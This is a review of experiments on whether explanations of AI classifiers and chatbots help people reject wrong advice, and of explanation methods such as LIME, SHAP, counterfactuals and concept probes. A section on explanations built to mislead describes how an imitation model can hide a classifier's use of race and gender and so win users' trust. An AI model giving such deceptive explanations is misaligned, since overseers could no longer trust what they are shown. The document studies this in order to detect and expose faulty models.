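When a doctor and a classifier disagree about an X-ray, an explanation is useful if it helps the doctor decide which of them is right. Researchers can test this by giving some people explanations and others only the system's answers, then counting how often each group accepts right and wrong advice. In several such experiments, people who were given explanations accepted both right and wrong advice more often.

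### Following a better system

Explanations can seem to improve people's judgement when they only make people more compliant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study in which all the AI's advice was correct. Anyone who followed it more often would have made better diagnoses, so the study can't show whether explanations would help people reject wrong advice. The researchers recommended that later studies include different types of AI error.

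A similar problem arises when an AI system makes some errors but is much more accurate than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) compiled earlier experiments on explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. In all seven experiments with full figures, people with the AI's help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Explanations could therefore have improved people's accuracy just by making them follow the AI more often.

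Bansal and colleagues instead used AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. Crowd workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same with book reviews, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the law questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each group. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For law questions, the researchers prepared a short argument because they had found no program that could write a reasonable one. Participants learned the right answer after each question and earned more for accurate answers.

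On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time working alone, 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. But on beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average.

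Book reviews were an exception: explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and so learned to doubt the AI. They proposed this reason after seeing the results, and testing it would require a separate experiment.

They also tried giving people a reason to doubt the AI. When its confidence was below a threshold, the screen showed evidence for its second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Even on the 25 reviews where the AI was least confident, it was right on 18, so low confidence alone was a poor guide to when it was wrong. On beer reviews, people who saw a version of this display with explanations written by a person were no more accurate than those who saw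 only the AI's answer and confidence, though more of them said the AI's assistance helped them (70 percent compared with 57 percent).

People and the AI did better together in these experiments than either did alone, which is unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. But opposite effects could have cancelled out in that average, as they did on the beer reviews, where explanations helped when the AI's advice was right and hurt when it was wrong.

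### Seeing how a model works

Developers can also build a model simple enough for users to see how it works, instead of explaining single answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model's predictions. The model wasn't a classifier, but the way the researchers varied what people saw is useful for classifiers too.

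The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Each bathroom, for instance, added $350,000. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some people and eight for others. On ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the model.

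People who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed theirs, even though following it more would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in their model on a five-point scale, but this difference had no visible effect on their reliance and didn't reappear in the second experiment.

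To test whether people could catch an error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Some participants could see the model's workings, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, which was enough information to spot the problem. Yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who couldn't see the workings.

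Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its errors better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, an on-screen note pointed out the unusual layout, and the harm from seeing the workings almost disappeared. The conclusion about errors depends heavily on one invented apartment, but the effect appeared in three of the four experiments.

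Machine learning experts can also miss problems when they use interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset, one of two interpretability tools, and a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted four problems in the data, and the data scientists found an average of one each. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the model's prediction spike at that age. Four data scientists found this problem. Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, three noticed arbitrary categories for working hours, and one noticed that the same kind of job appeared under several names.

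Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. They tended to favour deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less. The research shows that a tool and technical training often aren't enough to find a fault, but neither part of it had a comparison group without a tool, so it can't show that the tools caused the misplaced trust.

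### Explanations that expose errors

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The studies mainly measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

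The highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything. This fits the researchers' prediction that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. A small maze is easy to solve without a path, but in a large one, following a path takes much less effort than searching for one.

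The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". People who saw the directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. The researchers also made errors more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

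In another study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. This suggests that some overreliance in experiments happens because people see little reason to make an effort.

These maze experiments show how helpful an explanation can be when it always reveals the error, but few real explanations do that. For example, a heatmap that highlights the correct part of a lung can't show a doctor that the shadow there isn't pneumonia.

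### Clinicians with biased and unbiased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether image explanations would help clinicians notice a faulty model. In an online experiment, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. The AI predictions came from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one, such as a model that favoured pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. That model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, so an alert clinician had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

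Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. The table shows how much the predictions changed this figure.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, and even this improvement could be due to chance. The clinicians knew far more about lungs than the crowd workers in other experiments knew about their tasks, but they still didn't reliably reject a prediction when its heatmap pointed to the wrong place.

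*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations for clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, and then to 88.5 percent with the map. The second gain was not statistically significant and amounts to one extra correct scan for every five surgeons. Because the map always came last, some of that gain could have come from looking at the scan again. These averages don't show whether the map had different effects when the AI's prediction was right and when it was wrong.

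The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were reporting attitudes and weren't medical experts, so the result is weak evidence of which explanation would help a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis.

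### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. In the first round, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Participants said that explanations, sources and contradictions affected how much they relied on ChatGPT, so the researchers tested all three in an experiment with 308 people.

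Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants never learned whether Theta's answers were right. Each question had two possible answers, so participants' overall accuracy can be calculated from the acceptance rates.

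| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

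Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases. Explanations also made people more confident, both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, since they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

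Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still got the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but didn't click. The links may explain only part of that difference, since people who click may also be more careful in other ways.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it didn't. Some people clearly noticed the contradictions, but with only three such questions, something else about them could explain part of the difference. The 70 percent acceptance rate is more striking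 than the difference, because readers of the Brazil explanation needed only to notice that 213 is about half of 430.

### The same kind of help on two tasks

The effects of written explanations can vary greatly between tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used visual puzzles in which people choose one of eight images to complete a pattern. In their first study, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when they saw the answer and then stayed about the same, at 49 percent. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

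In the next study, 100 students each solved ten puzzles, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. A third study used a similar design with 80 students and questions from the law school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six questions out of ten. The researchers counted how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right ones.

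| Task | What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions | Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
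| Law questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people seem to have corrected more than twice as many of the AI's errors with probabilities (30 of 80) as with written explanations (13 of 80). But each group had only 20 people, who saw four wrong answers each. The differences in correction across the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and overall accuracy hardly differed. The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the written explanations, while a network trained on this type of puzzle produced the probabilities. Some of the gap may therefore have come from the errors each system made rather than from what people were shown.

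On the law questions, the AI's explanations worked best. They helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, and only the group that saw them beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. The gain in accuracy is more certain than the gain in corrections, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, and one may be a copying error. With 20 people per group, the size of the gain is also uncertain.

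This result goes against Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations made people less accurate on law questions when the AI was wrong. The experiments used different AI systems. The newer experiment reused the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and people did much better with the explanations that the AI wrote. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps more when it has the same form as the problem. A reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Probabilities may have been less useful on the law questions because the AI, ChatGPT-5, was often very confident in its wrong answers.

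The layout of an explanation also matters. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 university participants judge six formats for the reasoning behind GPT-5's answers to problems involving arithmetic, logic and facts. Some of the texts contained one planted error, and participants had to locate it or say there was none. This measures how well people find errors, not whether they take advice.

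| Format of the reasoning | Chose it as their favourite | Found the planted error | Saw an error where there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Participants most often said that the series of smaller problems made errors easiest to locate, but it was one of the worst formats for finding errors and had the highest rate of false alarms. Each person judged only one text in each format, so the false-alarm figures are consistent with 2 mistakes in 26 texts for plain reasoning and 5 in 24 for smaller problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences in finding errors are larger, but each text had its own planted error, and some may have been easier to spot.

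Lim and colleagues also told participants to look for errors. Someone using a chatbot at work must first decide whether to check at all, and a format that works well once people are checking may not encourage them to start.

### Why reasons make people agree

Researchers have proposed several accounts of why explanations make people accept more advice. One is that people may take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining the reasons it gives. Consistent with this, twenty-eight of Kim and colleagues' participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one wrote that a missing explanation made its answer "too hard to trust".

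If this account is right, explanations should increase acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. They did in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in Bansal and colleagues' tasks with beer reviews and law questions. The account would also explain why some data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' research still favoured a model whose explanations made no sense.

But the competence account also predicts that people would accept more wrong maze exits with written directions than with no explanation, and they didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as evidence against the account. Their experiment wasn't a strong test of it, though, because they tried to prevent trust from affecting the results. For instance, they called the AI's answers "suggestions" and didn't disclose how accurate the AI was. The price experiments are harder to reconcile with the account, since people who saw the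 simple model's workings followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. Contradictions also made people less likely to accept an answer, which wouldn't have happened if they had ignored the content of explanations.

The content of an explanation can therefore lower trust as well as raise it, for example by revealing a problem that users would otherwise have missed. Visser and colleagues cite a suggestion that this is one reason experiments on explanations and trust have had mixed results.

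Vasconcelos and colleagues favour the view that people check an answer when doing so seems worth the effort, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. This view predicted most of the maze results, including the effect of the larger reward. It also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that most participants didn't open the links. Those who did took about twice as long per question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

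This account seems less able to explain why an explanation would make people accept more wrong answers. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, people should rely on the AI as much as they would without it. Comments from participants in Bansal and colleagues' study suggest a possible answer. Of those who mentioned using the highlighted words, around 30 percent said the highlights helped them read reviews faster. Suppose a review opens by praising a beer's smell and ends by calling it undrinkable. If the AI calls the review positive and highlights only the praise, a reader can save effort by stopping after the first line, and so agree with the AI without seeing the evidence against its answer.

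A third possibility is that people read explanations but don't know enough to judge them. This fits the study by Palod and colleagues, in which people without advanced training accepted more than half of a model's wrong answers to very hard exam questions. It would also explain why experienced data scientists were less likely to accept nonsensical explanations, and why Lim and colleagues' participants found so many of the errors planted in plain step-by-step reasoning. Some of those errors were in simple arithmetic, which nearly anyone could check.

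Missing knowledge can't explain the maze results, since everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall. It also can't explain why people overpriced the apartment with three bathrooms. A note pointing out the layout nearly removed the harm from seeing the model's workings, so people seem to have known enough to correct the price but failed to notice the layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' explanation, information overload, fits this result better. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study knew where to look for pneumonia on an X-ray, but they may not have known what a heatmap in the wrong place implied about the prediction.

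These accounts can all be partly right. A doctor may be too busy to check a heatmap, may check it without understanding it, or may feel reassured just because it is there. To separate the causes, researchers could show some doctors the classifier's real heatmaps and others heatmaps taken from different patients. If both groups followed the classifier more than doctors with no heatmap did, the presence of a heatmap, rather than its content, would be reassuring them. Giving half of each group more time would show how much their reliance depended on effort.

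### How far the results carry

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or students, not professionals at work. The wider evidence is also unsettled. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of many ways to help people rely on AI appropriately, including explanations. Seven studies found a positive effect, five found a negative effect and six found no explicit effect, though a study could count in more than one group.

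The low stakes in these experiments probably make overreliance look worse than it would be in a hospital. If 50 cents makes people check mazes more carefully, the risk of harming a patient should make doctors more careful too. But a doctor on a night shift may have much less time for each X-ray than a volunteer has for a maze. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that professional training doesn't prevent overreliance, although the stakes were low for their clinicians too, because they were judging written cases rather than treating patients.

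Researchers also have to make errors much more common than in a good product. If a classifier were wrong on 2 films in 100, an experiment with 25 films would contain an error only about 40 percent of the time. The AI in Cohen and colleagues' study was wrong on 40 percent of questions, and the one in Kim and colleagues' study was wrong on half. People who learn the right answers as they go will soon become suspicious of such a system. With a classifier that is almost always right, they might stop checking long before its first error, so experiments could overestimate how many errors people would catch.

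How researchers obtain wrong explanations also matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues drew paths that visibly crossed walls, which made errors easier to catch than usual. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct, so its explanations were written to defend that answer. They say these explanations were similar to its ordinary responses, but a model that reaches a wrong answer by itself may leave different clues, such as a step where its reasoning visibly changes direction.

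Finally, the experiments were short. They took a median of 15 minutes in Kim and colleagues' study and an average of 13 to 16 minutes in Bansal and colleagues'. A doctor who used the same classifier for a year, and found out which of its diagnoses had been wrong, might learn what its heatmaps tend to look like when it makes a mistake. She might equally get so used to the heatmaps that she stops looking at them.

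## Designing explanations for classifiers

In the maze experiments, people could catch the AI's mistakes because a wrong path visibly crossed a wall. A designer choosing an explanation for a pneumonia classifier needs to know what a doctor would see if the classifier were wrong. That depends on the explanation method, and every method exposes some errors and hides others.

### Feature attribution

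Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by altering the input many times and recording how the classifier's score changes. It works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs. For a chest X-ray, the steps are:

1. Divide the film into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies of the film, each with a random set of patches greyed out.
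3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the pneumonia score.
4. Count a copy more heavily the more it resembles the original film.
5. Choose a small number of patches, such as ten, and give each one a weight, so that adding up the weights of the visible patches reproduces the scores as closely as possible.

The doctor sees the patches with the largest weights. If greying out the corner that contains the hospital's marker lowers the pneumonia score a lot, that corner gets a large weight.

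In symbols, f is the classifier and g is a simple model that adds up weights. LIME picks the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy and π(z) is its similarity to the original. L is small when the simple model and the classifier give nearly the same scores to copies close to the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For images, it is zero up to the chosen number of patches and infinite beyond that, so it works as a strict limit.

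Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME could reveal its fault. In the 20 training photos, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photo contained snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, labeling a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations.

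| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The test was easy, because anyone can see snow in a photo and nearly half the students had thought of it unaided. It also had no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without explanations.

In a second, harder test, crowd workers compared explanations of two classifiers that sorted online messages into Christian and atheist ones. The first was right on 94 percent of its test set, partly because it relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting". The researchers removed many such words before training the second. Its accuracy on the test set was lower, at 88.6 percent, but it was right on 69 percent of a new collection of websites, compared with 57.3 percent for the first. The workers usually picked the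 second classifier, despite its lower test accuracy.

So attribution can expose a classifier that uses an irrelevant feature, provided the feature is visible and the user knows it is irrelevant. But attribution can also mislead, because a film with grey holes in it is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and its scores on the copies may reveal little about how it classifies real films. A sum of weights may also fit the classifier badly, even near the original film. And since the copies are random, two runs can highlight different patches. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined such sources of uncertainty in LIME and warned against overlooking them.

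SHAP starts from the average score over all patients and divides the gap between that average and this patient's score among the patient's features:

score = average score + contribution of age + contribution of blood pressure + …

The program calculates each feature's contribution by switching features one at a time from another patient's values to this patient's, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score when that feature is switched. Suppose a heart disease classifier adds 0.4 to the score only for patients who are over 50 and get chest pain during exercise. Compared with a younger patient without chest pain, an older patient with it gets 0.2 for age and 0.2 for pain. The older patient's score would fall by 0.4 if they were 50 or younger, but a doctor who sees the 0.2 for age might conclude that it would fall by only 0.2.

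*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) includes a plot that could mislead a doctor. The contribution of age rises from younger to older patients, but the classifier would give the patient being assessed a lower risk if that patient were older. The paper proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation stating what a user may conclude from it. For SHAP, the card varies the age of about 50 similar patients and draws one line for the smallest change in the prediction and another for the largest. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the contribution plot as the effect of age.

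### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed a decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that she would have got it if she had earned £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would have been enough.

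To find it, a program searches for the nearest input that gets a different label. Suppose the bank approves any score of 0.50 or more and calculates

score = 0.20 + 0.01 × income in thousands of pounds − 0.15 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment scores 0.35. She would reach 0.50 with an income of £45,000 or with no missed payment. The bank decides how the program weighs pounds against missed payments, and this determines which change counts as smaller. If the missed payment is a clerical error, only the counterfactual about the missed payment tells her what to dispute. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

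A counterfactual changes the classifier's label but not necessarily the true label, as *iFlip* (2026) reminded participants in its user study. This makes it useful for catching errors. If a pneumonia classifier changes its answer when a program erases the hospital's marker from an X-ray, the doctor knows that something is wrong, because the patient's lungs are the same. But a change of label can also be meaningless to her, because pixel changes too small to see can flip an image classifier's answer. The program therefore has to restrict its search to realistic X-rays, and the result then depends on how the program models a realistic lung.

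People also read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. In a hypothetical example from Günther and colleagues, a bank advises a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account to reapply when she has $14,000. She saves for two years and reapplies at 34, perhaps with a higher income. The explanation applied to a 32-year-old with her old income, so a complicated classifier might reject her at 34. The card for a similar loan decision shows how much the applicant needs to save and that saving more would also work. It also shows that the advice fails if she opens a checking account and may fail if she changes jobs.

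An experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to counterfactuals that state a range of values. In it, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI's prediction. People who saw counterfactuals with ranges made better estimates than people who saw no explanation, while feature importance scores and counterfactuals with single values made no significant difference. The experiment found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation, so single values may have helped only a little less, although the paper calls ranges clearly superior. People who had seen ranges also chose more often to let the AI decide. This probably helped them, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but it doesn't show that they could tell when the AI was wrong.

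### Similar cases

A program can find similar cases by comparing the lists of numbers that the network computes for each film. The doctor then sees the closest past films with their confirmed diagnoses. Another method, based on influence functions, ranks the training films by how much each affected the current prediction.

Past cases from the training data can reveal a fault that a heatmap can't, because a heatmap only highlights what is in the image being classified. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch that researchers had added to the training images. When it then misclassified an image without the patch, a heatmap didn't help, but a method that traced the prediction back to particular pixels in the training images revealed the patch. Something similar could happen with a collapsed lung. If most training films of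 collapsed lungs also show a chest tube, a classifier may miss the condition in a patient who hasn't been given a tube yet. Showing the user several training films that all contain a tube might reveal the problem.

Matching cases can persuade users even when they match for an irrelevant reason. A classifier may treat X-rays as similar because they came from the same machine, so five pneumonia cases from one portable machine can look like strong evidence. As reported earlier, example-based explanations led people to accept more correct advice but also to give up more of their own correct answers. A designer could reduce this risk by always including the most similar X-rays with the opposite diagnosis.

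### Concepts

To test whether a pneumonia classifier uses a concept such as "fluid in the lung", researchers collect chest X-rays with and without fluid and record the network's activations for each. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart, which gives them a direction in the network that represents fluid. A method called TCAV then counts how often a small step in that direction raises the pneumonia score. Doctors can judge an explanation in terms of fluid more easily than a list of pixels, and anyone could see the problem if the classifier turned out to respond to "hospital marker".

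The probe is the weak point. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. For example, patients with fluid in their lungs are often too ill to stand, so many of their X-rays come from portable machines. A probe for fluid may therefore detect portable machines instead, and the screen would then show the doctor a plausible medical reason for a bad prediction. Even accurate concept predictions may not help much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which people who saw a model's concept predictions agreed with the model more but made no better decisions.

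### Models people can read

The surest way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model simple enough to read. In an additive model, each feature contributes an amount that depends on that feature alone, so a doctor can look up what an age of 43 adds to the score. Günther and colleagues point out that in such a model, SHAP's contributions mean exactly what people expect. A rule set, another readable model, consists of statements such as "if the defendant has missed a court date and has been arrested before, then risky".

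Readable models can reveal faults that accuracy tests would miss, such as a rule that mentions race. But a model that reads X-rays can't be fully readable, because no short list of rules about pixels describes pneumonia. A hospital could still make the last step readable. A neural network would score each finding on the X-ray, and an additive model would combine those scores with the patient's age, temperature and blood tests. The doctor could then see how the findings led to the diagnosis, but not how the network scored them.

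### Explanations built to mislead

If a classifier is too complex to read, a developer can train a readable model to imitate it and present that model as the explanation. The usual test is how often the two models give the same answer. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that an imitation can pass this test and still leave out important features that the classifier uses.

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts a program should use when it advises judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted the program to consider were past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates, along with three rule sets that imitated it. Forty-one of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the imitations,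 and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Same answer as the classifier | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First imitation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second imitation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third imitation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

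Each group had only about ten students, but the differences were very large. The trick works because other facts can stand in for race. If everyone in one neighbourhood were of one race and everyone in the next were of another, a rule about neighbourhoods would always give the same results as a rule about race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an imitation can mislead in this way even if its output always matches the classifier's.

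An honest developer who tries several imitations and keeps the one users like best could end up with the third by accident. Letting users ask their own questions may help. When six other students could ask for explanations organised by race or gender, only one trusted the classifier. But six people are too few to establish much, and this approach depends on users thinking of the right question.

### Faults that nobody suspects

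In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when users don't know which spurious correlation to look for. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained classifiers to estimate bone age from the X-rays. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85 percent of the time.

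When a film contained the tag, heatmaps of the flawed classifier usually highlighted it, but heatmaps of a sound classifier that did not use the tag often highlighted it too. Users could not learn from films without the tag that it mattered. When the researchers blurred the background of the images instead of adding a tag, heatmaps and concept tests were both poor at detecting the problem.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings of a flawed classifier:

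| Explanation | Users without a warning | Users warned about possible false cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for users without a warning. The explanations lowered the flawed classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt. But a 3 is neutral, and influential training images also lowered the rating of a sound classifier to 3. Only people who had both a warning and a concept-based explanation rejected the flawed classifier.

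The husky test had better results because the students were looking at photos full of snow. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* proposed another way to measure whether explanations from flawed and sound models can be told apart, and argued that some methods may detect unknown faults after all. Even if they can, a busy user might not notice those faults from the explanations.

More recent work automates the search. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a program that looks for sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations. The researchers planted five false cues in their training data, and the classifiers learned to use four of them. The program clearly identified three of those four, described the other too vaguely (as a continuous sound instead of wind), and raised no false alarms. *UNMASK* (2026) does something similar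 for text. It searches the training data for features that correlate with a label, then tests which of them the classifier uses, since a classifier may ignore many of the patterns in its data.

Before installing a pneumonia classifier, a hospital could search thousands of chest X-rays for anything that tends to appear with the diagnosis, such as a marker or a tube, then digitally add or remove it and see whether the classifier's score changes. A doctor looking at one heatmap at a time can't easily do this.

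### When the advice appears

A good explanation doesn't help users who don't examine it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

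| | Advice shown at once | Commit, wait or click |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.62 |

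Overreliance fell by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on those questions, choosing the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the fall in overreliance from 30 to 26 percent could be due to chance. The effects of the three delays didn't differ significantly.

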